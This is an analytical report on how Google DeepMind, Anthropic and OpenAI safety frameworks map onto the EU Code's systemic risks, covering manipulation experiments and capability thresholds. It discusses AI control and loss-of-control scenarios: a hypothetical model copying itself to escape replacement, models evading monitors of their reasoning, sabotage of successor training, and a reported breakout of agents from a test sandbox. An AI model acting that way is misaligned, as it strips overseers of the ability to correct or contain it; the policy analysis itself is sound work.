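The Code defines the target of manipulation by who the person is, while Google DeepMind's framework defines it by the situation. If a company used a model to mislead a judge who was deciding whether to break up the company, the judge would be a high-stakes decision-maker under the Code. Google DeepMind's framework would cover the case only if Google DeepMind had identified court cases as a high-stakes context, and the framework does not list these contexts.

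Google DeepMind's level also covers fewer means of manipulation than the Code's entry. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) described the level as being about "direct human-AI interactions". A propaganda agency might use a model to write 10,000 fake local news stories, each adapted to the fears of one town. The readers would never interact with the model, so the level would not cover this use, but the Code's entry could.

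The framework also differs from the Code in its use of "and". Read literally, it requires a model to change people's behaviour as well as their beliefs, while distorting their beliefs is enough for the Code. If a model convinced millions of people that an honest election was stolen but they did nothing about it, that would be enough for the Code but not for the framework.

Google DeepMind's framework is closer to the Code on severity than OpenAI's was. Google DeepMind did not define "severe" by a number of deaths or an amount of money. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report*, published in November 2025, lists economic, physical and psychological harm among the possible outcomes of manipulation, along with harm to society such as "democratic degradation". A stolen election could therefore count as severe even if nobody died.

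Nobody can measure "severe scale" directly, which is a drawback because the Code requires measurable tiers for manipulation. A signatory using this level would therefore need test results as a proxy. Google DeepMind's framework uses alert thresholds for this purpose.

### Version 3.1 and loss of control

Google DeepMind published version 3.1 on 17 April 2026. Its main addition was the Tracked Capability Level, a lower threshold for harm that is significant but not severe. A model at a tracked level needs an assessment of the remaining risk but not a full safety case.

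| Domain | Critical level | Tracked level | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to add severe expected harm | The same kind of help, with significant harm | 2+ |
| Cyber | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add severe expected harm | None | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation | As in version 3.0, still exploratory | None | 2+ |
| Machine learning R&D and misalignment | Substantially accelerates AI progress; fully automates the work of any AI research team at Google | Stealth and situational awareness | 3 for acceleration, 4 for automation |

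The cyber domain has had only one level since version 3.0. Google DeepMind dropped the level for cheap attacks on weakly defended organisations and no longer defines the remaining level by a tenfold cut in cost.

Security level 2+ is RAND's level 2 plus protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. Google DeepMind's examples include background checks, dedicated insider-risk teams and a search for signs of tampering in the training data. This brings the framework closer to the Code's requirement on insider threats.

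Google DeepMind applied the higher security to harmful manipulation but did not give it a tracked level. A model that tipped a few mayoral elections might do significant harm without reaching the severe scale required for the critical level, in which case the framework would not call for safeguards. The company said it might add tracked levels for other risks as its threat modelling develops.

The larger change was to loss of control. When the company announced version 3.0, Flynn and colleagues wrote that models might interfere with their operators' ability to "direct, modify or shut down" their operations, which is close to the Code's idea of the risk. But the two levels for this risk were only illustrative. In version 3.1, Google DeepMind merged misalignment with machine learning R&D and turned the first illustrative level into the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness. The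 definition stayed nearly word for word the same. A model reaches the level when the company can no longer rule out that the model would significantly undermine human control.

Google DeepMind will now regularly assess the risk of misalignment in any model that reaches this level. It must also find the remaining risk acceptable before it releases the model or uses it internally for high-risk work, such as building security systems or automating AI research. In the invented case of the server-management model that copied itself to escape replacement, the company would have to make and justify a decision. In July 2025, it had said only that it might put a release on hold.

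The match with the Code's loss-of-control entry remains partial:

- **Deceiving overseers and resisting shutdown** come under the tracked level if the model is stealthy enough.
- **Creating or improving AI models** comes under the two critical levels for machine learning R&D.
- **Self-replication** has no level of its own, although the recommended security is also meant to stop a model from copying its own weights out of the company.
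- **Seeking power** has no level of its own either.

Google DeepMind also removed the second illustrative level, for models able to undermine control even when another system monitors their written reasoning. The only thresholds above the tracked level are now based on what a model can do for AI research, so none covers a model that becomes much better at escaping supervision but no better at research. The Code requires at least one tier that a signatory's model has not yet reached, so a company whose model had passed the tracked level would have to rely on the research levels or write a new level.

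In a review titled *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a team member at GovAI, an organisation that studies AI governance, welcomed the tracked levels but called the definition of this one "notably vague". The reviewer could not tell which tests would decide whether a model had reached it. Google DeepMind's earlier report partly answers this. Gemini 3 Pro solved 3 of 11 challenges on situational awareness and 1 of 4 on stealth, and the company concluded that the model had reached neither of the old levels. But the framework does not specify what score would meet the new one.

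The company can also accept a model at the tracked level if it judges the model very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous. That judgment depends on the company being able to observe those tendencies, and stealthy models are the most likely to hide them.

Google DeepMind's frontier safety page still listed version 3.1 as the newest at the end of July 2026. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) still used critical and tracked levels.

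The GovAI reviewer also noted that Google DeepMind, unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, did not appear to have written a separate compliance framework. Its manipulation threshold is therefore in the same document as its other thresholds, and reaching it triggers the company's own safeguards.

### How Google DeepMind measures manipulation

On 26 March 2026 King announced the results of nine experiments on manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiments, which tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people: 3,590 in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India. In each country the researchers ran one experiment on public policy, one on finance and one on health.

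The researchers distinguish between measuring efficacy, which is whether people change their beliefs or behaviour after talking to the model, and propensity, which is how often the model uses manipulative tactics, whether or not they work. The distinction follows from their definition of manipulation as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason. On that definition, a manipulative conversation wrongs the person even if it fails, and its effects may do further harm.

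Each participant first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to one of three groups of roughly equal size:

- In the **explicit steering** group, the model had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics.
- In the **non-explicit steering** group, the model had the hidden goal but no such instructions. The researchers told it not to deceive people or invent information.
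- In the **control** group, participants read a set of cards that favoured one side and did not talk to a model.

The conversations lasted at least five exchanges. Participants then gave their opinion again and decided whether to act on it. In the policy experiments they could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus, worth $3 in the US, to a campaign group. One of the British topics was whether the police should use live facial recognition in public. In the finance experiments they divided an imaginary $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one, then chose whether to stake a real $1 bonus on their strategy. In the health experiments they chose between two food supplements, for example a sleeping tablet that works quickly but leaves some users groggy and a slower one with few side effects. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were all fictional, and the researchers told participants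 this afterwards.

The researchers reported efficacy as odds ratios, which compare the odds of an outcome after a conversation with the odds after reading the cards. A ratio of 1 would mean the odds were the same. In the finance experiments, for example, some participants initially preferred the fund that the model or the cards argued against. With explicit steering, 327 of them switched and 175 did not, which gives odds of about 1.87. With the cards, 153 switched and 282 did not, which gives odds of about 0.54. The odds ratio is therefore 3.44.

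| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing belief became stronger | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | 1.04 / 0.73 |
| Belief switched sides | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / 0.79 |
| Signed a petition or asked for expert advice | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Committed money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.16 / 1.02 |

The first number in each cell is for explicit steering and the second for non-explicit steering. The model had its largest effects in finance. In the policy experiments it changed opinions and gained more signatures, but the increase in donations was not statistically significant. In health it had little effect on behaviour, and with non-explicit steering it was worse than the cards at strengthening people's beliefs.

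Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training may have made it repetitive and less engaging on health. The health cards were also more persuasive than the others, perhaps because the researchers presented them as reviews by ordinary users. In finance, some of the effect may have come from people understanding the choice better after discussing it. The researchers call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because it counts every change of mind, including those that followed from good arguments.

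The propensity results cover only the policy experiments. The researchers used another language model to check the tested model's messages for eight tactics, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. It found at least one tactic in 30.3 percent of messages with explicit steering and in 8.8 percent without. These figures are uncertain because the judging model was right about 95 percent of the time on clear examples but agreed with human raters on only 57 percent of a deliberately hard set.

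When instructed to manipulate, the model used manipulative tactics more than three times as often, but the instruction did not significantly change any of the four outcomes in the policy experiments. A company that only counted tactics could therefore misjudge how much influence its model has. Some tactics may backfire, since people were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt. They were more likely to do so where it blamed other groups or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting.

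The results also differed by country. Indian participants were more likely to commit money in the policy and health experiments, even though their existing beliefs strengthened less often. Results in the UK and the US were more alike. The researchers conclude that results from one place may not apply in another. This matters for the Code because none of the three countries is in the EU.

### What the Gemini reports say

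Google DeepMind first used these tests in its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro. The company found the model more effective at manipulation than the baseline without generative AI, but not significantly more effective than earlier models. It concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had reached neither the critical level nor the alert threshold below it.

Comparing a new model with earlier ones is useful because every model undergoes the same kind of test, so a sudden jump would stand out. The comparison is a weaker measure of the absolute level of risk, because a new model that was no worse than earlier ones would still be dangerous if they already were.

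The company also limited its framework to the outcomes of manipulation, leaving out the wrong that manipulative tactics themselves do to people. Akbulut and colleagues argue that a company should test for both before release, partly because a model's behaviour is easier to observe in advance than its effects. They also write that the Code defines manipulation mainly by harmful outcomes, but they support this by citing Article 5 of the AI Act, which bans certain manipulative practices only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The Code's entry concerns the distortion of beliefs or behaviour itself, including by influence that people cannot detect, so it is not limited to outcomes in the same way.

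King noted that the study did not test safeguards or cover dangerous subjects such as terrorism, which Google DeepMind tests separately. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, looked at such subjects in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*. In August 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro and models from OpenAI and Anthropic almost always tried to persuade on controversial topics and conspiracy theories, though less often on clearly harmful topics. FAR.AI later found that the GPT and Claude models had improved and that Gemini had become worse. These results are evidence of the models' propensity to attempt persuasion, and the March study is a good reason not to treat them as evidence of its effects.

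Google released its report on Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026. Mowshowitz wrote in *Gemini 4 Argon* that the company could not rule out that the model had reached various thresholds. He was referring to the framework as a whole and gave no result for manipulation. He also wrote that Argon recognises much more often that it is being tested. This could make propensity harder to measure, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test than it would with real users.

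### From a changed opinion to large-scale harm

The Code's entry concerns large populations and powerful decision-makers, while the experiments measured effects on individual paid participants. To illustrate the gap, suppose ten million people vote on police use of facial recognition and one side leads by 100,000 votes. In the policy experiments, 45.7 percent of people who initially disagreed with the model switched sides after talking to it without explicit steering, compared with 31.5 percent of those who read the cards, a difference of about 14 percentage points.

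If the losing side held such conversations with 200,000 voters, half of them opponents, about 14,000 people would switch because of the model. Each switch narrows the gap by two votes, so the gap would shrink by 28,000 votes and the result would stand. If the campaign reached two million voters, the shift would be 280,000 votes and the result would change. The experiments measured the 14 points but not how many people would agree to talk, and the outcome depends on both.

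The calculation also assumes that the new opinions last until polling day. Akbulut and colleagues measured opinions immediately after the conversation, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that most of the effect in their own experiments wore off within months. Real voters would also hear from the other side. Participants in the policy experiments could not leave their browser window, so that they would not discover that the campaign groups were invented, but this also prevented them from checking the model's claims. Such checking is one of the social defences that Google DeepMind could rely on when it recommends only modest security for manipulative models.

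For these reasons the experiments may overstate the danger, but they could also understate it, because the conversations were short and written, and the model had no special knowledge of the person. King wrote that the company plans to study audio, video and models that can act on their own, and is looking for ethical ways to test deeply held personal beliefs, where people may be easier to influence.

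Such research is limited because researchers cannot ethically cause serious harm to measure it. Akbulut and colleagues defend using small harms as an indicator, arguing that many small effects on individuals can add up to a large effect on society. This argument is reasonable for elections and for financial fraud against thousands of people, where the total damage grows with the number of victims.

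The argument does not work for the Code's other target, the high-stakes decision-maker. A central banker who receives misleading advice from a model has a professional staff, years of experience and a strong reason to check it, unlike someone choosing between two imaginary funds for a $1 bonus. The central banker may therefore be harder to manipulate, but a single success could do more damage than thousands of successes with ordinary investors. To test that risk, a company would need a different experiment, such as one in which former officials make decisions in a realistic simulation while receiving misleading advice from a model.

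## Anthropic's scaling policy and its separate compliance framework, December 2025 to 2026

Anthropic divided its risks between two documents, whereas Google DeepMind put manipulation in the same document as its other thresholds. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary and has had four thresholds since February 2026: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI systems and one for automated research. Its Frontier Compliance Framework, which describes how the company meets legal duties, covers more risks, and by July 2026 it covered all four of the Code's systemic risks, including harmful manipulation.

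### A framework for a Californian law

Anthropic published the compliance framework on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect. The law requires large AI developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), Anthropic was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply.

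Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or by evading the control of its developer or user. The definition does not list changing what people believe as a way for a model to contribute.

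When Anthropic announced the framework, it listed the categories as cyber offence, CBRN threats, and "the risks of AI sabotage and loss of control". These categories follow the law fairly closely. The main difference is in cyber, where the law counts attacks that a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight, while "cyber offence", which is also the Code's term, can include a model that helps a human hacker.

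In the announcement, Anthropic also mentioned a tiered system for evaluating models in each category, but did not define the tiers or indicate how capable a model has to be at cyberattacks, for example, before Anthropic adds safeguards under this framework.

Anthropic supported SB 53 partly because the law would stop companies from quietly abandoning their safety commitments as models grew more capable or competition increased. The scaling policy has no such legal protection, and Anthropic rewrote it two months later.

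### The rewrite of February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. In the new version, Anthropic argues that a company which paused alone could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow the recommendations if other developers don't.

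For example, at the second threshold for biological weapons, Anthropic recommends protections strong enough that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to steal the model or reliably get around its safeguards. It thinks this would probably require security at about level 4 on RAND's scale. Its own plan, however, is to use protections "at least as strong as" its existing ASL-3 measures and apply them to a wider range of uses.

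Anthropic promises to delay a model in only two situations, both involving models that reach the threshold for automated research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety, and Anthropic has not yet matched their precautions. It says it would "strongly consider" a pause in other cases. The Code's test of acceptable risk makes no exception based on what competitors do.

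The main new requirement is that Anthropic publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must describe the risk that remains after Anthropic's safeguards, discuss whether its models have crossed any thresholds, and explain why the company thinks the benefits justify the risk. Outside review is required only if a report covers a model above the automated research threshold and Anthropic has redacted so much that outsiders can't judge its conclusions. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's board, can also request a review.

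Anthropic has changed the policy often. Anthropic's version 3.4, of 8 July 2026, was the fifth version in less than five months.

### Two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons

The first threshold, for non-novel weapons, is nearly the same as the old CBRN-3 threshold, which concerned help for people with basic technical training. It covers only weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages", and Anthropic has removed radiological and nuclear weapons from it.

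The second threshold covers novel weapons. Under the February definition, a model reached it if it could significantly help attackers, such as a moderately funded team with expert support, cause damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. In May, Anthropic lowered the required damage to a level comparable to COVID-19 but required more of the model. It must now replace scarce human expertise, so that a well-resourced team could design, test and spread a new agent without recruiting one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities.

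The change makes the threshold easier to reach in one respect and harder in another. Suppose a model halves the time such a team needs to design a virus, but the team still has to hire a specialist to work out how to spread it. The February definition could have counted this as significant help if the virus was dangerous enough, but the current one does not because the team still needs the specialist.

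### Misaligned systems in high-stakes settings

The third threshold concerns AI systems that could commit sabotage with irreversible consequences. To reach it, a model must have a moderate ability to pursue goals on its own and to hide what it is doing, and people must rely on it heavily and give it extensive access to sensitive assets. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the model could substantially and irreversibly raise the odds of a later global catastrophe.

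Anthropic expects this threshold to apply first inside AI companies. A model that helps train its successor could secretly give it harmful goals, then alter the evidence researchers use to check whether the successor is safe. The same model might not reach the threshold if it only answered customers' questions about hotel bookings.

This threshold replaced an indirect approach in version 2.2, which required Anthropic to make a written case about misalignment only once a model reached AI R&D-4, the junior researcher level. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that level, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and relied on more subjective judgement than the company would like. It still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage.

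Two weeks later, Anthropic had replaced the AI R&D-4 threshold. The new threshold is better suited to the danger, because a model could sabotage a company's work without being able to replace a junior researcher. The timing still invites the suspicion that Anthropic removed a limit just as its models were approaching it, but Anthropic kept reporting on misalignment, which its Risk Reports have to cover.

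### Automated research and the doubling test

The fourth threshold covers AI systems that fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-level research teams. It applies to fields such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI, where sudden progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power. For now, Anthropic tests for this only in AI research. A model can reach the threshold in either of two ways.

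The first is full replacement, which requires Anthropic's models to be able to do the work of all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic defines this as within a factor of five. If those employees cost $1 billion a year, models that did the same work for $4 billion would count.

The second is a doubling of the rate of AI progress. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the rate it would otherwise expect, and at twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. Automation must also plausibly have caused much of the increase, so that progress seems likely to accelerate further.

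Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one, as in the old AI R&D-5 threshold. In Anthropic's example, computing power and efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold increase. At double the rate, the combined increase in one year would be roughly 81-fold.

Three invented cases show how the test works. Suppose models normally improve by 10 points a year on some broad measure of ability.

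- Progress rises to 20 points, largely because AI systems now run most experiments, and it looks set to accelerate further. The model has reached the threshold.
- Progress rises to 20 points because the company bought far more computer chips. It has not, because automation did not cause the increase.
- Progress stays at 10 points, but it would have fallen to 4 without AI, because new chips became scarce. It has not reached the threshold in this case either.

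Anthropic settled the third case in version 3.4. It argued that the trend might continue, with the slowdown elsewhere cancelling out the help from AI. The threshold is meant to mark the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems at an increasing pace. Anthropic admits that this has been difficult to define.

The reasoning makes sense for a measure of speed, but speed is only part of the danger. In the third case, more than half the company's progress comes from AI, and its staff may no longer understand much of the research even though the pace looks normal. The threshold for misaligned systems might cover this, but the one for automated research would not. Anthropic writes that it may be sensible to add thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure, but it had not done so by July.

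### What the policy leaves out

The table compares the Code's four systemic risks with the scaling policy, SB 53 and the compliance framework as Anthropic described it in July 2026. "Covered" means Anthropic lists the risk in the framework.

| Entry in the Code | Scaling policy, version 3.4 | SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk | Compliance framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Two thresholds, for chemical and biological weapons only | Expert-level help with any of the four types | Covered |
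| Cyber offence | Absent | Attacks by a model without meaningful human oversight | Covered |
| Loss of control | Thresholds for misaligned systems and automated research | A model evading its developer's or user's control | Covered, with AI sabotage |
| Harmful manipulation | Absent | Absent | Covered |

The current scaling policy has no threshold covering the hypothetical physics graduate with a stolen radiation source, a case that fell under CBRN-3 in July 2025. Anthropic gives no reason in the policy, but METR left radiological and nuclear weapons out of a tier in its sample framework because radiological weapons have a low expected death toll and nuclear material is hard to get. These are reasonable grounds for giving such weapons less attention, but a signatory of the Code still has to assess them.

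The policy also no longer mentions cyber operations among its risks, although Anthropic's models have become much better at finding weaknesses in software. Version 2.2 had listed cyber operations as a capability under ongoing assessment.

On loss of control, the policy is closer to the Code than it was in 2025 because it now deals with sabotage directly, but it covers only sabotage that makes a global catastrophe more likely. The hypothetical model that copied itself to a rented machine to avoid being replaced at a logistics company would probably not qualify, because it had no access to anything that could cause one. Version 2.2 had only a checkpoint for self-replication, and the policy no longer includes it.

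METR's sample framework also had separate tiers for sabotage and for AI research, so a signatory could organise its assessment of loss of control in a similar way. But METR set its research tier far lower. A model would reach it if it succeeded half the time on machine learning projects that take an expert at least eight hours, or if it made researchers more than twice as fast.

The scaling policy uses the word "manipulate" when discussing AI systems that tamper with their own training and tests or deceive their users. A customer who used Claude to mislead half a million voters would not bring the model to any of the policy's four thresholds. The policy no longer includes the footnote in which Anthropic recognised the risks of highly persuasive models.

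Anthropic says the policy is incomplete because it wants the policy to focus on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most. It will use separate documents to deal with regulatory requirements that "exceed or differ from what the RSP covers". It uses "catastrophic" to mean harm on the scale of threats to human existence or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". If a model gave expert help to a criminal whose chemical weapon killed 60 people, the harm would be far below that scale but above the threshold in SB 53.

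This division keeps the policy short and lets Anthropic set its own priorities. But someone who reads only the Responsible Scaling Policy, the better-known document, would conclude that Anthropic has no thresholds for cyberattacks or manipulation. The tiers in the compliance framework show whether it does.

### Manipulation enters the compliance framework

Anthropic does not appear to have published a separate framework for the EU Code and seems to use its Frontier Compliance Framework for that purpose as well. Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026), a web page about its safety practices, describes the framework as serving "SB 53 and other regulatory requirements" but does not name the other requirements.

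The list of risks is the best evidence of a link to the Code. In the version of the hub dated 23 July 2026, Anthropic described the framework in almost the same sentence as in December 2025 but added "harmful manipulation". The framework's risks now match the Code's four, and the new one has the same name as in the Code. SB 53 can't explain the addition, because its definition of catastrophic risk does not include manipulation.

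Anthropic probably added manipulation because of the Code, which it had signed a year earlier, though it has not said so on the hub. The date of the change is also uncertain. The hub was up to date ten days before the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August, but Anthropic could have revised the framework at any time since December.

The addition reversed Anthropic's 2025 position that persuasion was not understood well enough to include in its commitments. Anthropic must now assess the risk, at least on paper. Its description on the hub does not include the tiers for manipulation or explain how it measures the risk, so readers cannot tell from it whether Anthropic runs experiments with thousands of people, as Google DeepMind did, or uses a simpler method.

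Anthropic had studied some related subjects before this. In August 2025, it listed election integrity and cybersecurity among the risks it assessed without a threshold (Anthropic, 2025), and both were still on the equivalent list in July 2026. Work on election integrity does not necessarily measure manipulation, though. For example, a test might check whether Claude gives voters the correct polling date without measuring how well it could talk someone out of voting.

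### How Anthropic applies the categories to its models

Anthropic (2026) wrote that its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview covered tests relating to both the scaling policy and the compliance framework. Anthropic may therefore still test a model for a risk that the policy leaves out.

Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release because the model could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and exploit them by itself. The scaling policy has no threshold for cyber risk and did not require this restriction. Anthropic gave the model to selected partners for defensive work, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and fix weaknesses first.

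For some models, Anthropic also restricts cyber uses that could help either attackers or defenders, such as searching for vulnerabilities, but lets security professionals apply for access. In its June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model refused malicious requests in the company's coding tool much more reliably than its predecessor, but also refused more harmless ones.

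These measures are real safeguards, and keeping Mythos Preview from the public was a costly one. But Anthropic made that decision case by case. Its scaling policy contained no cyber commitments, so releasing the model to everyone would not have broken any.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 followed in September 2026, and Anthropic's summary of its release decision used categories from the scaling policy. Anthropic treated the model as having "CB-1 capabilities", its label for the non-novel weapons threshold, and gave it the same chemical and biological protections as Claude Opus 5. It also found that "autonomy threat model 1", which probably refers to misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, applied to the model. Manipulation did not feature in that decision, though Anthropic may have tested for it elsewhere.

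Anthropic assesses related behaviour when it studies a model's alignment (how well the model behaves as its developers intend). Sonnet 5 showed less sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and took fewer risky actions on its own initiative than the model before it. These results cover only part of the Code's entry because they concern what a model tends to do to its own users. A model that is honest by default could still write effective deceptive messages for a customer who asked for them.

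### The risks Anthropic wants governments to regulate

In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a third list, this time for legislators. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), aimed mainly at the US federal government, would impose duties on developers in four risk categories:

- biological weapons
- offensive cyber operations
- loss of control of AI systems
- automated research and development that could accelerate or amplify the other three

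Anthropic chose risks whose harm would be severe and hard to reverse, and which advanced AI could plausibly make possible in the near term. The duties would apply to companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations, the same figure as in the AI Act, and that either have more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

These companies would have to test their models for each of the four risks, publish the results and report serious incidents within 15 days. They would also have to start hiring independent evaluators within six months of the law's enactment.

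The list differs from both of Anthropic's documents. It includes cyber operations, for which the scaling policy has no threshold, but leaves out chemical weapons, for which the policy has two. Cyber operations may be included because the proposal uses a definition of catastrophe similar to California's, which sets a much lower bar than the scaling policy's. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also points out that advanced models can already find critical software flaws on a large scale, which puts hospitals and the power grid at risk.

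Anthropic gives automated research its own entry, as the first draft of the Code did but the final text does not. Anthropic defines this risk by its effect on the other risks, but the entry would still require companies to test for automated research and report on it separately, even if people remained in control of every model.

Manipulation is not on the list, and it was also missing from Anthropic's 2025 proposal for federal legislation, which mentioned CBRN harms and misaligned models. Anthropic covers manipulation in its compliance framework but has not asked American legislators to require other companies to do the same.

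The omission would matter if the proposal became law. Under one of Anthropic's options, a government agency could seek fines or a ban on further releases if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe in one of the four categories. A finding that a model could swing a national election would not be grounds for either, unless the model also posed one of the listed risks.

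## OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework brings manipulation back, May 2026 onwards

On 28 May 2026, thirteen months after it stopped tracking persuasion, OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which names harmful manipulation as a risk. It also covers cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control, so its list matches the Code's four systemic risks. It sets capability levels for all of these except manipulation.

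### One document for two laws

The framework serves as both the document that California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish and the public summary of OpenAI's Safety and Security Framework under the EU Code. The AI Office receives the full version, which may contain details that the summary leaves out.

OpenAI uses "systemic risk" in the framework to mean both catastrophic risks under the Californian law and systemic risks under the AI Act. Its definition covers foreseeable and material risks of severe harm, including the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses in a single incident.

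OpenAI does not say where these figures come from, but they closely match SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk. Neither the AI Act's definition of systemic risk nor the Code's list includes such figures. SB 53 differs only in that it also counts serious injuries, so a chemical attack that killed 20 people and gravely injured 200 would pass California's threshold but not OpenAI's. OpenAI could still treat the attack as severe, because the word "including" makes the figures an example of severe harm, not a minimum. The Code requires this flexibility, because a signatory cannot ignore one of the four risks on the grounds that few people would die.

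The risk descriptions also combine the two laws. For cyber offence and CBRN, OpenAI copied the Code almost word for word, including the reference to CBRN accidents. For loss of control, it took the Code's description of people no longer being able to direct, modify or shut down a model, and added crimes from California's SB 53 that a model might commit on its own, such as extortion or theft. SB 53's definition doesn't mention manipulation, so OpenAI almost certainly included that risk because of the Code.

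### The tiers for cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control

| Tier | Cyber offence | CBRN | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Helps about as much as public sources do, or gives material help with known methods of attack | Gives little advantage over a search engine, or minor help to experts | Completes complex tasks, but not at expert level; deceives only in narrow tests that prompt it to |
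| 2 | Removes the bottlenecks that keep small organisations from scaling up attacks | Helps people with basic training create known biological or chemical threats | Does long, complex tasks about as well as an expert; can reliably evade detection, including monitoring of its written reasoning |
| 3 | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems by itself, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or produces a biological threat without human help | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects; is so stealthy that monitoring cannot rule out that it is evading control |

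For cyber offence and CBRN, Tiers 2 and 3 are nearly identical to the high and critical thresholds in the Preparedness Framework. Like those thresholds, the CBRN tiers at these levels cover only biological and chemical threats. OpenAI says it will keep developing threat models for nuclear and radiological weapons. Helping the hypothetical physics graduate who has a stolen radiation source would therefore still not place a model in either tier, although the Code names radiological weapons.

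The new document goes further on loss of control than the Preparedness Framework, which has no thresholds for deception or for deliberate underperformance in tests. But each tier combines two abilities, doing complex work and hiding from supervision, and a model might have only one of them. A model that could fool every monitor but program only as well as a trainee would meet half of the description of Tier 2, and OpenAI does not say whether that is enough.

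None of the tiers mentions self-replication or resisting shutdown. OpenAI calls the loss of control tiers exploratory, except where they concern AI self-improvement. But the tier descriptions do not mention AI research either, so the only clear thresholds for self-improvement are still those in the Preparedness Framework.

To place a model in a tier, OpenAI starts with tests whose cutoff scores it set in advance. A low score can help rule out that the model has reached the tier, but a high score does not prove that it has, so OpenAI also considers evidence such as expert attempts to draw out dangerous abilities and expensive tests by outside groups. It treats the result of any one round of testing as a minimum estimate of the model's abilities, because better tools might later get more out of the same model. In some cases it has treated a model as having reached a tier only because it could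 not rule out that it had.

If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI will not deploy the model until further safeguards reduce the risk. The safeguards it lists include automated classifiers, human review and investigations of misuse. It does not match them to particular tiers or say how sure it must be that they work. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April 2025 version, similarly argued that without a stated level of assurance, that version was not much of a commitment.

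The public text also lacks the safeguards for each tier and the forecast of future tiers that the Code requires, though the full version might include them. It says OpenAI "may" ask outside experts for help, while the Code normally requires independent testing.

OpenAI wrote in May that its models ran in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) with restricted outgoing connections by default. This protection failed less than two months later, in July, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face.

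### Harmful manipulation has no tier

OpenAI defines harmful manipulation as risks from "the strategic distortion of human behavior". Its examples are influence operations, election interference, and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion or undermine democratic processes. The hypothetical foreign intelligence campaign that used half a million friendly accounts to keep voters at home easily fits this definition, even though nobody would die. The lack of deaths was the main difficulty in fitting it under the definition of severe harm that OpenAI adopted in 2025.

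OpenAI's definition is narrower than the Code's in two ways. The Code covers the distortion of behaviour or beliefs, while the main part of OpenAI's definition mentions only behaviour, although its examples include "public opinion", which involves beliefs. The Code also covers the manipulation of "high-stakes decision-makers", whereas OpenAI's examples are all coordinated campaigns. If a lobbyist used a model to mislead a single minister for months, the Code's definition would clearly apply. OpenAI's might too, since its examples are not a complete list, but a team that based its threat models on those examples could easily miss the case.

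The bigger problem is measurement. The manipulation section has no table like those for the other risks. Instead, OpenAI writes that "this risk tier" is subject to further research and may change substantially, but it doesn't define a tier. It explains elsewhere that it estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three risks but is still in the early stages of developing an approach for manipulation.

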